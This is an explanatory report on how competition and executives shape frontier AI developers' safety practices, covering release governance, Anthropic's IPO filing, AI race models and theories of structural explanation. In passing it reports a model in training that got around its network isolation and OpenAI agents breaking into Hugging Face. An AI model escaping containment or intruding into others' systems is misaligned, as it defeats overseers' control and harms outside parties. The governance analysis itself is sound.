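# How commercial incentives and internal decision-makers shape AI developers' safety practices

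## What is being explained, and who makes the decisions?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek also train large models. These companies compete for customers, investors and computing power. They also decide, largely by themselves, how thoroughly to test a model before releasing it to the public, what to disclose about its dangers, and whether to stop training one that has begun to misbehave.

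Each of those decisions concerns a safety practice, meaning anything a developer does, or declines to do, to limit harm from its models. Declining counts because a company that skips a test has also decided how much risk to accept. Observers disagree about where safety practices come from. If market pressure produces them, replacing a chief executive will change little, and only rules that bind every rival at once are likely to help. If they come from the convictions of the people in charge, it matters a great deal who those people are and who can overrule them.

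### The kinds of safety practice

A capability test checks whether a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one that measures how much a model could help someone through five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a model "High" if the model significantly widens an existing route to such harm, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented one. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

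System cards are reports on tests and risks that developers publish alongside a model. On its Transparency Hub (last updated in July 2026), Anthropic promises one with each new model family, covering the model's abilities, known limitations and results from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Frontier safety frameworks are standing policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023.

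Developers can also restrict who gets a model or pause training. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to the launch partners of a defensive computer security programme, then to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

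Spending is the hardest practice to see from outside. Some of it pays for research, as when Anthropic funds outside organisations to develop better tests, and some is absorbed into running costs. For example, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put OpenAI's new monitoring at "about 20% of compute overhead". The breach happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

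These practices put very different burdens on a company. Publishing a system card mostly takes staff time, while halting training gives rivals days or weeks to catch up. A theory that correctly predicts which companies publish system cards could fail to predict which ones halt training.

### From the start of training to release

OpenAI publishes the most detailed account of who decides what, so its model Astra can serve as the example. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025, but the main bodies in the framework have remained in place so far. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, still mentions the same advisory group and board committee.

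In that post, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, customers get access to it. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage.

The beginning of this path is the least documented. The Preparedness Framework names no one who must approve the start of a training run, so the decision presumably rests with research leads and the executives who allocate computing power. OpenAI later argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, though it was still drafting the rules to that effect.

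Safety staff then run a set of automated evaluations and compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. This committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper investigation. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model it had put there, because with the right tools Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

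Staff then describe the planned safeguards, and the evidence that they work, in a second report. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others, but it cannot block anything. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The chief executive also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and may decide without consulting it. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information.

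OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also assigns responsibility under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act to one OpenAI company and under the European Union's code of practice to another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee risk for European purposes. When OpenAI published the document in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), so the chief executive remains the key figure in release decisions.

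OpenAI's written procedure also has a clause on competition. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. The clause does not require this change, so the chief executive still has to decide whether to make it.

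Anthropic's public description is less specific about people, and its Transparency Hub does not name the person who approves a release. Releases typically go to employees first, then to selected customers, and then to everyone. Every three to six months, Anthropic shares a Risk Report with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company.

All of this shows who has the authority to make decisions, but it is much weaker evidence of who made them. Even a team's existence can be in doubt. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounted a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team remained.

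### Three accounts of the same conduct

A company's commercial position is its revenue, capital, costs, customers and contracts, and how far it is ahead of or behind its rivals. A structural explanation accounts for a decision by the company's situation, and would hold whoever was in charge. A person or group has agency if they could have decided differently in the same situation and changed the result. Neither idea determines whether anyone is to blame. Even if competition fully explains why a company cut a test short, the people who cut it may still have done wrong.

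According to the market account, competition determines developers' safety practices. If one developer spends heavily on monitoring and halts training whenever a model misbehaves, its rivals release sooner, win the customers, raise more capital and hire away its staff. The cautious company must then relax its practices or fall behind, and if its chief executive refuses to relax them, investors will look for a new one. Over time, the companies left at the frontier will behave alike, regardless of what their founders believed.

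OpenAI has given this account some support. In an essay summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company argued that shared standards would keep more cautious developers from being put at a competitive disadvantage, and it offered its own pause in training in September 2026 as an example of caution that had hurt it competitively. A company that wants common rules has an interest in describing that harm as large. The example is also evidence against the account, since OpenAI did pause. A defender of the market account can answer that the pause lasted only 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and followed an incident in which a model in training got around its network isolation. After such an incident, continuing might have hurt the company more than stopping. That may well be right, but if every act of caution can be explained as self-interest, no evidence could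 count against the theory.

The leadership account holds that companies do what the people who run them care about. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reasoned this way when the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, blaming an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. His claim is an allegation in a lawsuit, and it is ambiguous, because a culture of growth might be what OpenAI's leaders chose or what any company with its investors and rivals would have developed. Admirers of a developer use the same form of argument when they credit its caution to its founders' convictions. The account has most trouble explaining why companies with very different leaders have similar safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR,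 a research organisation that tests AI models, lists features that recur across such companies, including conditions for halting development and arrangements for oversight.

A third position holds that competition sets limits and people choose within them. Many developers could stop for a month and stay at the frontier, but none could stop for five years. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any security incident. OpenAI's 11-day halt came after an incident. The two companies compete in the same market but gave different reasons for halts of different lengths, which suggests that they had some freedom to choose. How much is unclear, because Anthropic postponed new training while OpenAI interrupted work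 already under way.

This middle position sounds the most reasonable of the three, partly because it is the hardest to refute. Any decision fits it unless someone specifies in advance how wide the limits are. Theories of managerial discretion, the range of actions open to managers, are attempts to define these limits.

### Why any policy, and why this one?

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. "Why does OpenAI have a safety policy?" may mean "why does it have a policy rather than none?" or "why does it have this policy rather than another?" Philosophers of science call an answer to either question a contrastive explanation, because it explains why one thing happened rather than a stated alternative. The right answer may be different for each alternative.

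Much of the reason AI developers have safety policies in 2026 is legal. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European requirements, and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, does the same for California's law. A different chief executive would have faced the same laws. But Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, more than two years before its compliance framework, and still describes it as voluntary, so the 2025 law cannot explain why the company had a policy then.

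In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, the risk that models manipulate what people believe, from its Preparedness Framework. A year later its Frontier Governance Framework listed harmful manipulation as one of four categories of systemic risk, although OpenAI called its approach to the subject exploratory. Legal obligation is the most likely reason OpenAI assesses manipulation at all, but it does not explain why the company left the subject out of the Preparedness Framework, which it wrote for itself.

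There are competing answers for that second contrast. OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide remedies. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered in comments to Fortune (2025) whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues". He had no evidence for this suspicion beyond the change itself, but he was addressing the right question, and replying that every developer needs some policy would not have answered it.

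### Two substitution tests

The answers to two questions, taken together, help separate the influence of the person from that of the position. The first is whether someone else in the same post would have decided differently, given the same company, finances, rivals and available evidence. The second is whether the same person would have made the same decision at another company.

| | The same person would do the same elsewhere | The same person would act differently elsewhere |
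|---|---|---|
| **Another person in the post would decide the same way** | Something common to the whole industry explains the decision, such as a law or a shared belief | The company's own position explains it |
| **Another person in the post would decide differently** | The person's values or judgement explain it | Person and position both matter |

Nobody can run these experiments, so the evidence has to come from approximations, such as a change of chief executive, an executive who moves to a rival, or two companies that face the same problem in the same month. Each approximation has a flaw. Boards may choose a successor who resembles the last chief executive, or one hired to change course. It therefore matters whether "another person" means anyone competent or only the candidates a board would consider. People also choose their employers. If cautious researchers gather at one developer,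 its differences from rivals may reflect who joined it, even when they look like effects of its finances.

A disagreement inside one company would come closest to a clean case of the first swap. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised against a release and the chief executive went ahead, they would have reached different conclusions from the same evidence and in the same commercial position. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and lets employees request a summary of its recommendations. It also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but doesn't specifically promise to publish disagreements.

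Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the details of how developers build, evaluate and safeguard their systems as largely opaque. They want independent auditors to examine how companies make safety decisions as well as how models behave. OpenAI took a step in that direction in November 2026, when it agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its systems. The assignments ITPro lists cover models, training runs, monitoring and safeguards, but not how the chief executive makes decisions.

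## How much safety effort does commercial position predict?

If a company's commercial position explains its safety practices, we should be able to predict those practices without knowing who runs the company. The best-known attempt to do this is a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. The first team to finish takes the whole prize, but if it has been careless, the result may be a disaster for everyone.

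### The race model

Each team starts with a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow it down, so its final score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because the losers never finish.

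A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, treats the teams as firms. For a firm, enmity is roughly how much it loses by coming second.

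Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. Team A has 1.5, Team B has 1.1, and enmity is 1. If A took complete precautions, it would score 0.5, and B could win by setting its own safety just below 0.6. B would accept the resulting 40% risk of disaster, since a victory for A is worth nothing to it. A foresees this and cuts its safety to just under 0.4, which gives it a score B can't match even with no precautions. The chance of disaster is then about 60%, although A was ahead from the start and would have preferred to be careful.

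In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, A could choose a safety level of 0.8. B could still win by lowering its own safety level below 0.4, but it would gain nothing, because A's fairly safe victory would be worth just as much to B as its own riskier one. The risk would fall to 20%. If enmity stayed at 1 and A's lead shrank to 0.2, the risk would rise to 80%.

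Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the average risk of disaster in each case when μ is 2, assuming that no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The percentages are worked examples, not estimates of the risk from any real company.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
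|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. Knowing more about the race can also increase risk. When two teams don't know where they stand, giving up some safety only slightly improves their odds of winning, which isn't worth it at these settings. Once they can see that the race is close, the leader has to cut safety to protect a small lead. But more knowledge can also reduce risk. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 56% when two teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when they also know each other's.

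Racing leaves both teams worse off. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, each team's expected payoff before capabilities are randomly assigned is about 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both could bind themselves to complete safety. They would sign such an agreement if someone could enforce it, but it would be risky for either team to act on it alone.

In real competition, more than one AI developer can make money at a time, and each releases many AI models. Who bears the risk also matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, participants who ignore safety move faster and avoid its cost, but the danger falls only on them. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, it falls on everyone. AI companies are somewhere in between, since a reckless release can get the developer sued and do much greater harm to people outside the company.

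*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. If the risk is low, they can race indefinitely, and if it is high, they don't race. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back, which is nearly the opposite of the older model's result. The results probably differ because the teams in the older model choose only once, while firms that agree to go slowly have to check on each other. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, the pressure to race isn't fixed, and the same two rivals could race for years and then stop once both believed the danger was serious.

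The basic mechanism has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race with a Safe and an Unsafe option. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind tended more towards Unsafe. Attitudes to risk alone didn't explain this. The result may not carry over to AI companies, because the participants had no board to answer to and no customers who might have paid them to be careful.

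*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to artificial general intelligence isn't in a competitor's own interest, because it raises several risks, may bring smaller rewards than people expect, and makes the opponent more likely to race too. Supporters of racing, by contrast, treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the opponent does. If the paper is correct, a chief executive who races has misjudged the company's interests, and the explanation for the race would depend partly on what executives believe.

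### Commercial reasons to be careful

Businesses that buy AI may be willing to pay for safety, which in the race model is only a disadvantage to the company that provides it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand. He also argued that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster.

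His argument works best when the buyer would suffer the harm. A bank has good reason to pay more for a model that won't delete its records, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether that model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Trout (2025) draws a similar distinction in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He finds that market forces reinforce the law when accidents would hurt customers or the risks are small, but do too little to discipline developers when a catastrophe would mostly hurt outsiders.

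Liability can fill part of this gap by making companies pay for harm to outsiders. But a company can't pay out more than it has, a problem lawyers call judgment-proofness. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, its owners lose nothing more from a larger disaster, so liability gives them no further reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

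Insurers could supply some of the missing pressure by charging careless companies more, monitoring them, or refusing to cover them without certain precautions. But insurance also makes people less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's demands outweigh that effect. Trout thinks they could in frontier AI, but only if governments require a narrow form of cover for catastrophes. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in that conclusion. Anthropic has warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The largest risks may therefore have no insurer to require precautions.

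The threat of regulation gives developers a reason to prevent accidents that would alarm the public. Trout compares such an accident to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor failure that damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. But because all AI companies would share the damage and benefit from their rivals' caution, each has an incentive to leave the expense to others. Recruitment may be a better reason to spend on safety, because a company doesn't have to share the safety-minded researchers it attracts with its rivals. It is hard to judge how much safety work this motivates, since the same researchers may also come for the salary or the computing power.

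In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield accepted that customers, courts and regulators can give companies reasons to make safe products, but argued that competition could still lead AI developers to invest too little in safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites Askell's work, adds that once rivals have matched one another's cuts in testing, they all spend less on it than they would like, and their relative positions barely change.

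This requires a large reward for arriving first and companies that can't hold one another to an agreement. Trout's list of market distortions also includes buyers who know less about a product's risks than the seller does, and research that benefits rivals who didn't pay for it. Frontier AI meets most of these conditions to some degree. They apply least to ordinary reliability, which customers can test themselves, and most to protection against rare catastrophes.

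### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share offering, became public on 26 October and gives an unusually detailed account of a frontier developer's commercial position. A prospectus is also a sales document that lawyers have checked, so a long list of dangers may partly be a defence against future lawsuits.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), citing an amended filing, reported revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The company's net loss of $104 billion over those nine months came mostly from accounting adjustments. Before such adjustments, the business is close to breaking even, and it made its first operating profit, of almost $1 billion,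 between April and June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

Anthropic's revenue isn't secure. Five customers provided about a quarter of it, and many customers can reduce their spending or leave whenever they like, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* noted. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic and resell Claude, but they also build competing models. Amazon and Google are investors in the company too. Anthropic admitted that these partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

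Anthropic's largest obligations are for computing power. Press totals range from about $475 billion to $900 billion, mainly because they count different contracts. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) adds up the deals named in the October filing. *Anthropic’s S-1* (National Law Review) and *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (Mint) give totals from later versions of the filing.

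| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $475 billion | Probably six deals for computing capacity, with Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, which add up to $475.8 billion | Sum of amounts in Tom's Hardware |
| At least $518 billion | Six partners in a September draft, including $161.2 billion of equipment leases from Broadcom | CNA |
| $782–807 billion | Nine deals, including the Broadcom leases, AMD hardware and an estimated $125–150 billion for Google's chips | Tom's Hardware |
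| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases on 2 November, without another $150–175 billion that has no fixed amount | National Law Review |
| $900.9 billion | The same kind of total in a later version, with about half due through 2030 | Mint |

The figure of about $800 billion combines firm commitments with potential spending, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* pointed out about MarketWatch's $807 billion, so it doesn't measure fixed debt. Anthropic can cancel the SpaceXAI arrangement, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027, but it can't cancel most of its other arrangements unless the supplier fails to perform. In the September draft, about 80% of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

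These contracts make a long pause expensive, whoever is in charge. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If it held back new models long enough for customers to leave, it would still have to pay most of these bills.

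A short pause in training new models, by contrast, might even bring in money. Less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and the company said that customers wanted more than it could supply. Chips freed from training could presumably serve some of that demand. The pause would hurt the company later if rivals' models improved in the meantime.

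Anthropic presented safety to investors as both an advantage and an expense. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, in the September draft, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive", said the returns were unclear, and listed the work alongside computing power and expensive staff as competing uses of limited funds. The company also said it believed the market would reward "reliable, trustworthy, and secure" AI. Those qualities are useful to customers but don't clearly include protecting people who aren't customers.

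The draft gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had said separately that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent roughly $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the same share of that went to safety, it would come to about $360 million, or 2% of revenue. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different activities and one week may not be typical. It also leaves out salaries and the sales Anthropic loses when it restricts a model.

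Some safety rules put sales at risk. Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use Claude could put off customers. It also estimated that customers who broke its terms of service provided 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, according to Mint. Strict enforcement could therefore cost it around $2 billion over nine months. But some of those customers are probably rival developers that train their own models on Claude's answers. Cutting them off would protect Anthropic's lead, so strict enforcement wouldn't show whether its motive was safety or competition.

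Anthropic's disclosures about the pace of development fit the race model well. It told investors that a constant series of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded from the October filing that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators even if its competitors don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A company that wants investors to see it as normal has reason to do that, so the filing may understate what its leaders would give up.

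Anthropic also argued that it has to build more powerful AI to make AI safer, as The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reported. This may be true, since safety researchers learn things from the strongest models that they can't learn from weaker ones, but it is also very convenient for Anthropic commercially. If staying at the frontier serves both safety and revenue, outsiders can't tell from a decision to stay there which goal mattered more.

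### Are AI labs ordinary corporations?

Some critics think outsiders should stop calling AI developers "labs" and treat them as ordinary profit-seeking corporations. They argue that only large investors and technology companies can finance frontier models, and that these backers won't spend billions on a model the developer might refuse to release for reasons beyond legal risk. If one developer puts other goals ahead of profit, the backers can move their money and computing power to another.

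It follows that a special corporate structure or a voluntary safety policy will last only as long as keeping it does little harm to the business, and that a developer's proposals for regulation deserve the same suspicion as any other corporate lobbying. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because staff can sincerely believe that their company must win to do good, and investors will fund the companies whose staff believe it.

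In a Los Angeles Times column, Michael Hiltzik recalled that Google's founders went public with the principle "Don't be evil". Within a decade, the company had settled two federal privacy cases, one for $22.5 million.

Anthropic answers that it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to its filing, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes. Any company could say this. A better reply is that the critics' argument depends on backers being able to punish a developer, and their power to do so varies. Anthropic's founders will hold just over half of the ordinary votes, so new shareholders won't be able to replace them. The company still holds most of the $141 billion it has raised, and Mowshowitz reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Punishing Anthropic could also hurt suppliers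 such as Google, which expects at least $114.5 billion from it by 2033.

This reply is only partly convincing. Anthropic needs new investors less than it used to, but its computing contracts have made it more dependent on growth. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later, according to Tom's Hardware. Those contracts now put pressure on whoever runs the company, but that pressure is partly the result of its executives' decisions to sign them, and more cautious executives could have signed fewer.

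Even if Anthropic's executives cared only about profit, they would have to guess whether customers will reward caution, how likely a disaster is, and how governments would respond to one. Anthropic says the returns on safety are unclear, so two chief executives who cared only about profit could choose very different safety budgets. The ordinary-corporation view is a sensible starting point for judging promises that would be expensive to keep, but it is much less useful for predicting how much a particular company will spend on safety.

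### Predictions that could fail

If competition drives safety effort, a developer should put less effort into safety when its lead shrinks. Anthropic is a possible test case because its growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz judged that it had struggled against OpenAI. On the structural account, Anthropic should have become less cautious in those months, so the models it delayed in 2026 are important evidence.

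The account also predicts that companies will spend more of their safety budgets on making models reliable for paying customers than on protecting outsiders. The gap should narrow when new laws or a public accident make harm to outsiders more expensive for them. Companies with large bills they can't cancel should be less willing to accept long pauses than companies that can reduce their costs.

The strongest evidence against the claim that commercial position predicts safety effort would be a developer that repeatedly pays for an expensive precaution that its customers, insurers and regulators don't reward, while rivals in a similar position refuse. One such case wouldn't be enough, because the executives might have expected a reward that never came. The evidence would be stronger if they had written down the expected cost beforehand and gone ahead anyway. A large change in safety spending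 after a change of leader would also count heavily against the claim, if the company's commercial position stayed the same.

There is not yet enough data to test most of this. The 6% figure comes from a single week at Anthropic. To show whether safety spending follows commercial position, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would need to publish the same measure over several quarters, including some in which their position improved or worsened.

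## When does competition leave managers a choice?

A company's commercial position can fully explain a decision only if the company had no workable alternative. Economists, philosophers and organisation theorists have tried to work out when this is so. Most treat it as a matter of degree, so a company may have no choice about one safety practice but plenty about another.

### Selection without intention

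One reason to think that managers' intentions don't matter is that companies with unprofitable habits go out of business. Alchian (1950) gave the classic version of this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He thought that profit maximisation, which economists at the time usually assumed of firms, was meaningless as a guide to action when the future is uncertain, because each option has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. If one option has a higher average return and another has a smaller chance of a heavy loss, neither "maximises profit", and a manager can only prefer one range of outcomes to the other.

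He proposed looking at results instead. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving. They would have chosen it by luck, though an observer might think them wise. If someone moved the petrol stations to another road, only travellers on that road would keep going, so the traffic would shift even though no traveller had changed route.

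Asking managers about their reasons may reveal little about an industry. Suppose wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Alchian pointed out that the average firm may still end up with fewer workers per machine, because firms that already relied less on labour have lower costs and are more likely to survive. Similarly, every AI executive could truthfully deny that competition had ever changed their company's testing, and testing across the industry could still decline if the companies that tested most lost their customers.

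This kind of selection constrains frontier AI developers fairly weakly. A company only has to do better than its actual competitors, which Alchian compared to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. If all the leading developers spent the same share of their budgets on safety, none of them would fall behind because of it. These companies also haven't relied on profit to survive. Anthropic relied on investors' money for years before making its first operating profit in the spring of 2026, so its survival depended on whether investors believed in its future. Investors may disagree about whether caution helps.

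Competition also eliminates habits that risk a rare but ruinous accident much more slowly than habits that lose a little money every month. Suppose, for illustration, that careless testing gives a developer a 2% chance each year of an accident that ruins it. The developer would still have about an 82% chance of lasting ten years, and in the meantime the money it saved would help it compete against more careful rivals.

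Alchian himself warned against treating survival as proof of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians toss coins in pairs, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. For the same reason, a few years without a catastrophe at a handful of AI companies is weak evidence that their precautions work.

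According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire Alchian's essay for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. The mainstream reading suits the view that competition dictates safety practices, but Alchian's text only partly supports that view. He insisted that success comes from the actions companies have actually tried, "not from some set of perfect actions". If no developer has tried charging more for a much more heavily tested model, competition can't have shown that this strategy fails.

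### One exit or several

Selection works on groups of companies over years, but whether a particular manager had a choice on a given day depends on the situation they faced. According to Nightingale's *Situational determinism revisited* (1994), the philosopher Spiro Latsis distinguished "situational determinism" from other kinds of economic theory in 1972. A situational determinist theory derives what people do from their circumstances, using almost no information about the people themselves.

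If a burning room has one door, everyone who wants to live will leave through it, so their choice reveals nothing about their character. If it has four doors, we need to know what each person noticed and believed to explain which one they took. Similarly, a wheat farmer who can sell any amount at the market price, and nothing above it, has only one sensible price to set. A company with three large rivals has several, because its best price depends on what the rivals do next.

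Nightingale credits Latsis with showing how hard economists try to build fully deterministic models, but agrees with critics that Latsis's case for an alternative didn't fit the philosophy of science he was applying, that of Imre Lakatos. That dispute is about how to judge research programmes, so we can still ask how many courses of action a situation leaves open.

Few companies compete in frontier AI and their products differ, so managers seem to have more than one viable option in most decisions about testing and release. The main exceptions are legal duties, such as California's requirement to publish a safety framework.

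Debra Satz and John Ferejohn reached a related conclusion in 1994 about rational-choice theory, which explains behaviour by assuming that people choose the best means to their ends. They argued that the theory, though it looks like psychology, is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained", as Protevi (2016) summarises them in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. Under such conditions, replacing the individuals does not change the behaviour, so economists can assign an interest in profit to the post of manager without knowing who holds it.

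One of their examples is that political parties are more predictable than individual voters. Parties compete for a scarce resource, and a party that stops pursuing votes will probably lose power to one that hasn't, while a voter who chooses carelessly loses almost nothing. Another example is James Scott's work on peasants living close to starvation, whose position makes them avoid risk. A developer with three months of cash left is in a similar position, but Anthropic is not, because it has about $131 billion on hand.

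Severe competition makes it harder to judge executives by their conduct. A chief executive who cares deeply about safety may then act just like one who doesn't, so an early release is poor evidence of greed. Satz and Ferejohn warned against basing a theory of human psychology on behaviour in tightly constrained situations. Conduct is much better evidence of a person's values when competition is weak, but that is also when rational-choice theory predicts conduct least well.

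### How both explanations can be true

Suppose a chief executive approves a release after reading the test results. A journalist attributes the release to pressure from rivals, and the chief executive attributes it to the results. Both explanations can be correct. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit explain how in what *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023) calls their "program model" of structural explanation.

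A common illustration is a sealed glass flask of boiling water that cracks. A particular molecule breaks the glass by striking it hard enough, but the water's temperature also explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecule was almost certain to break the glass. The temperature "programs" for the crack, much as a computer program ensures a result that particular electrical events produce.

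A company can be in a similar condition, for example when a rival is a month behind, customers can switch easily, and the board would replace a chief executive who waited half a year. Somebody is then almost certain to approve the release at around that time. The chief executive who signed on Tuesday did cause the release, just as the molecule broke the flask, but if she had refused, someone else would have signed within weeks. We learn from the journalist's explanation that the outcome didn't depend on her, and from her own how it happened and why it happened that day.

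*In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit, 1992) disputes the assumption, which it attributes to the social theorist Jon Elster, that a more detailed explanation is always better, other things being equal. A transcript of the meeting where executives decided to release a model would be far more detailed than a sentence about competition from rivals. But it could still leave out the fact that any other group of executives would have made the same decision.

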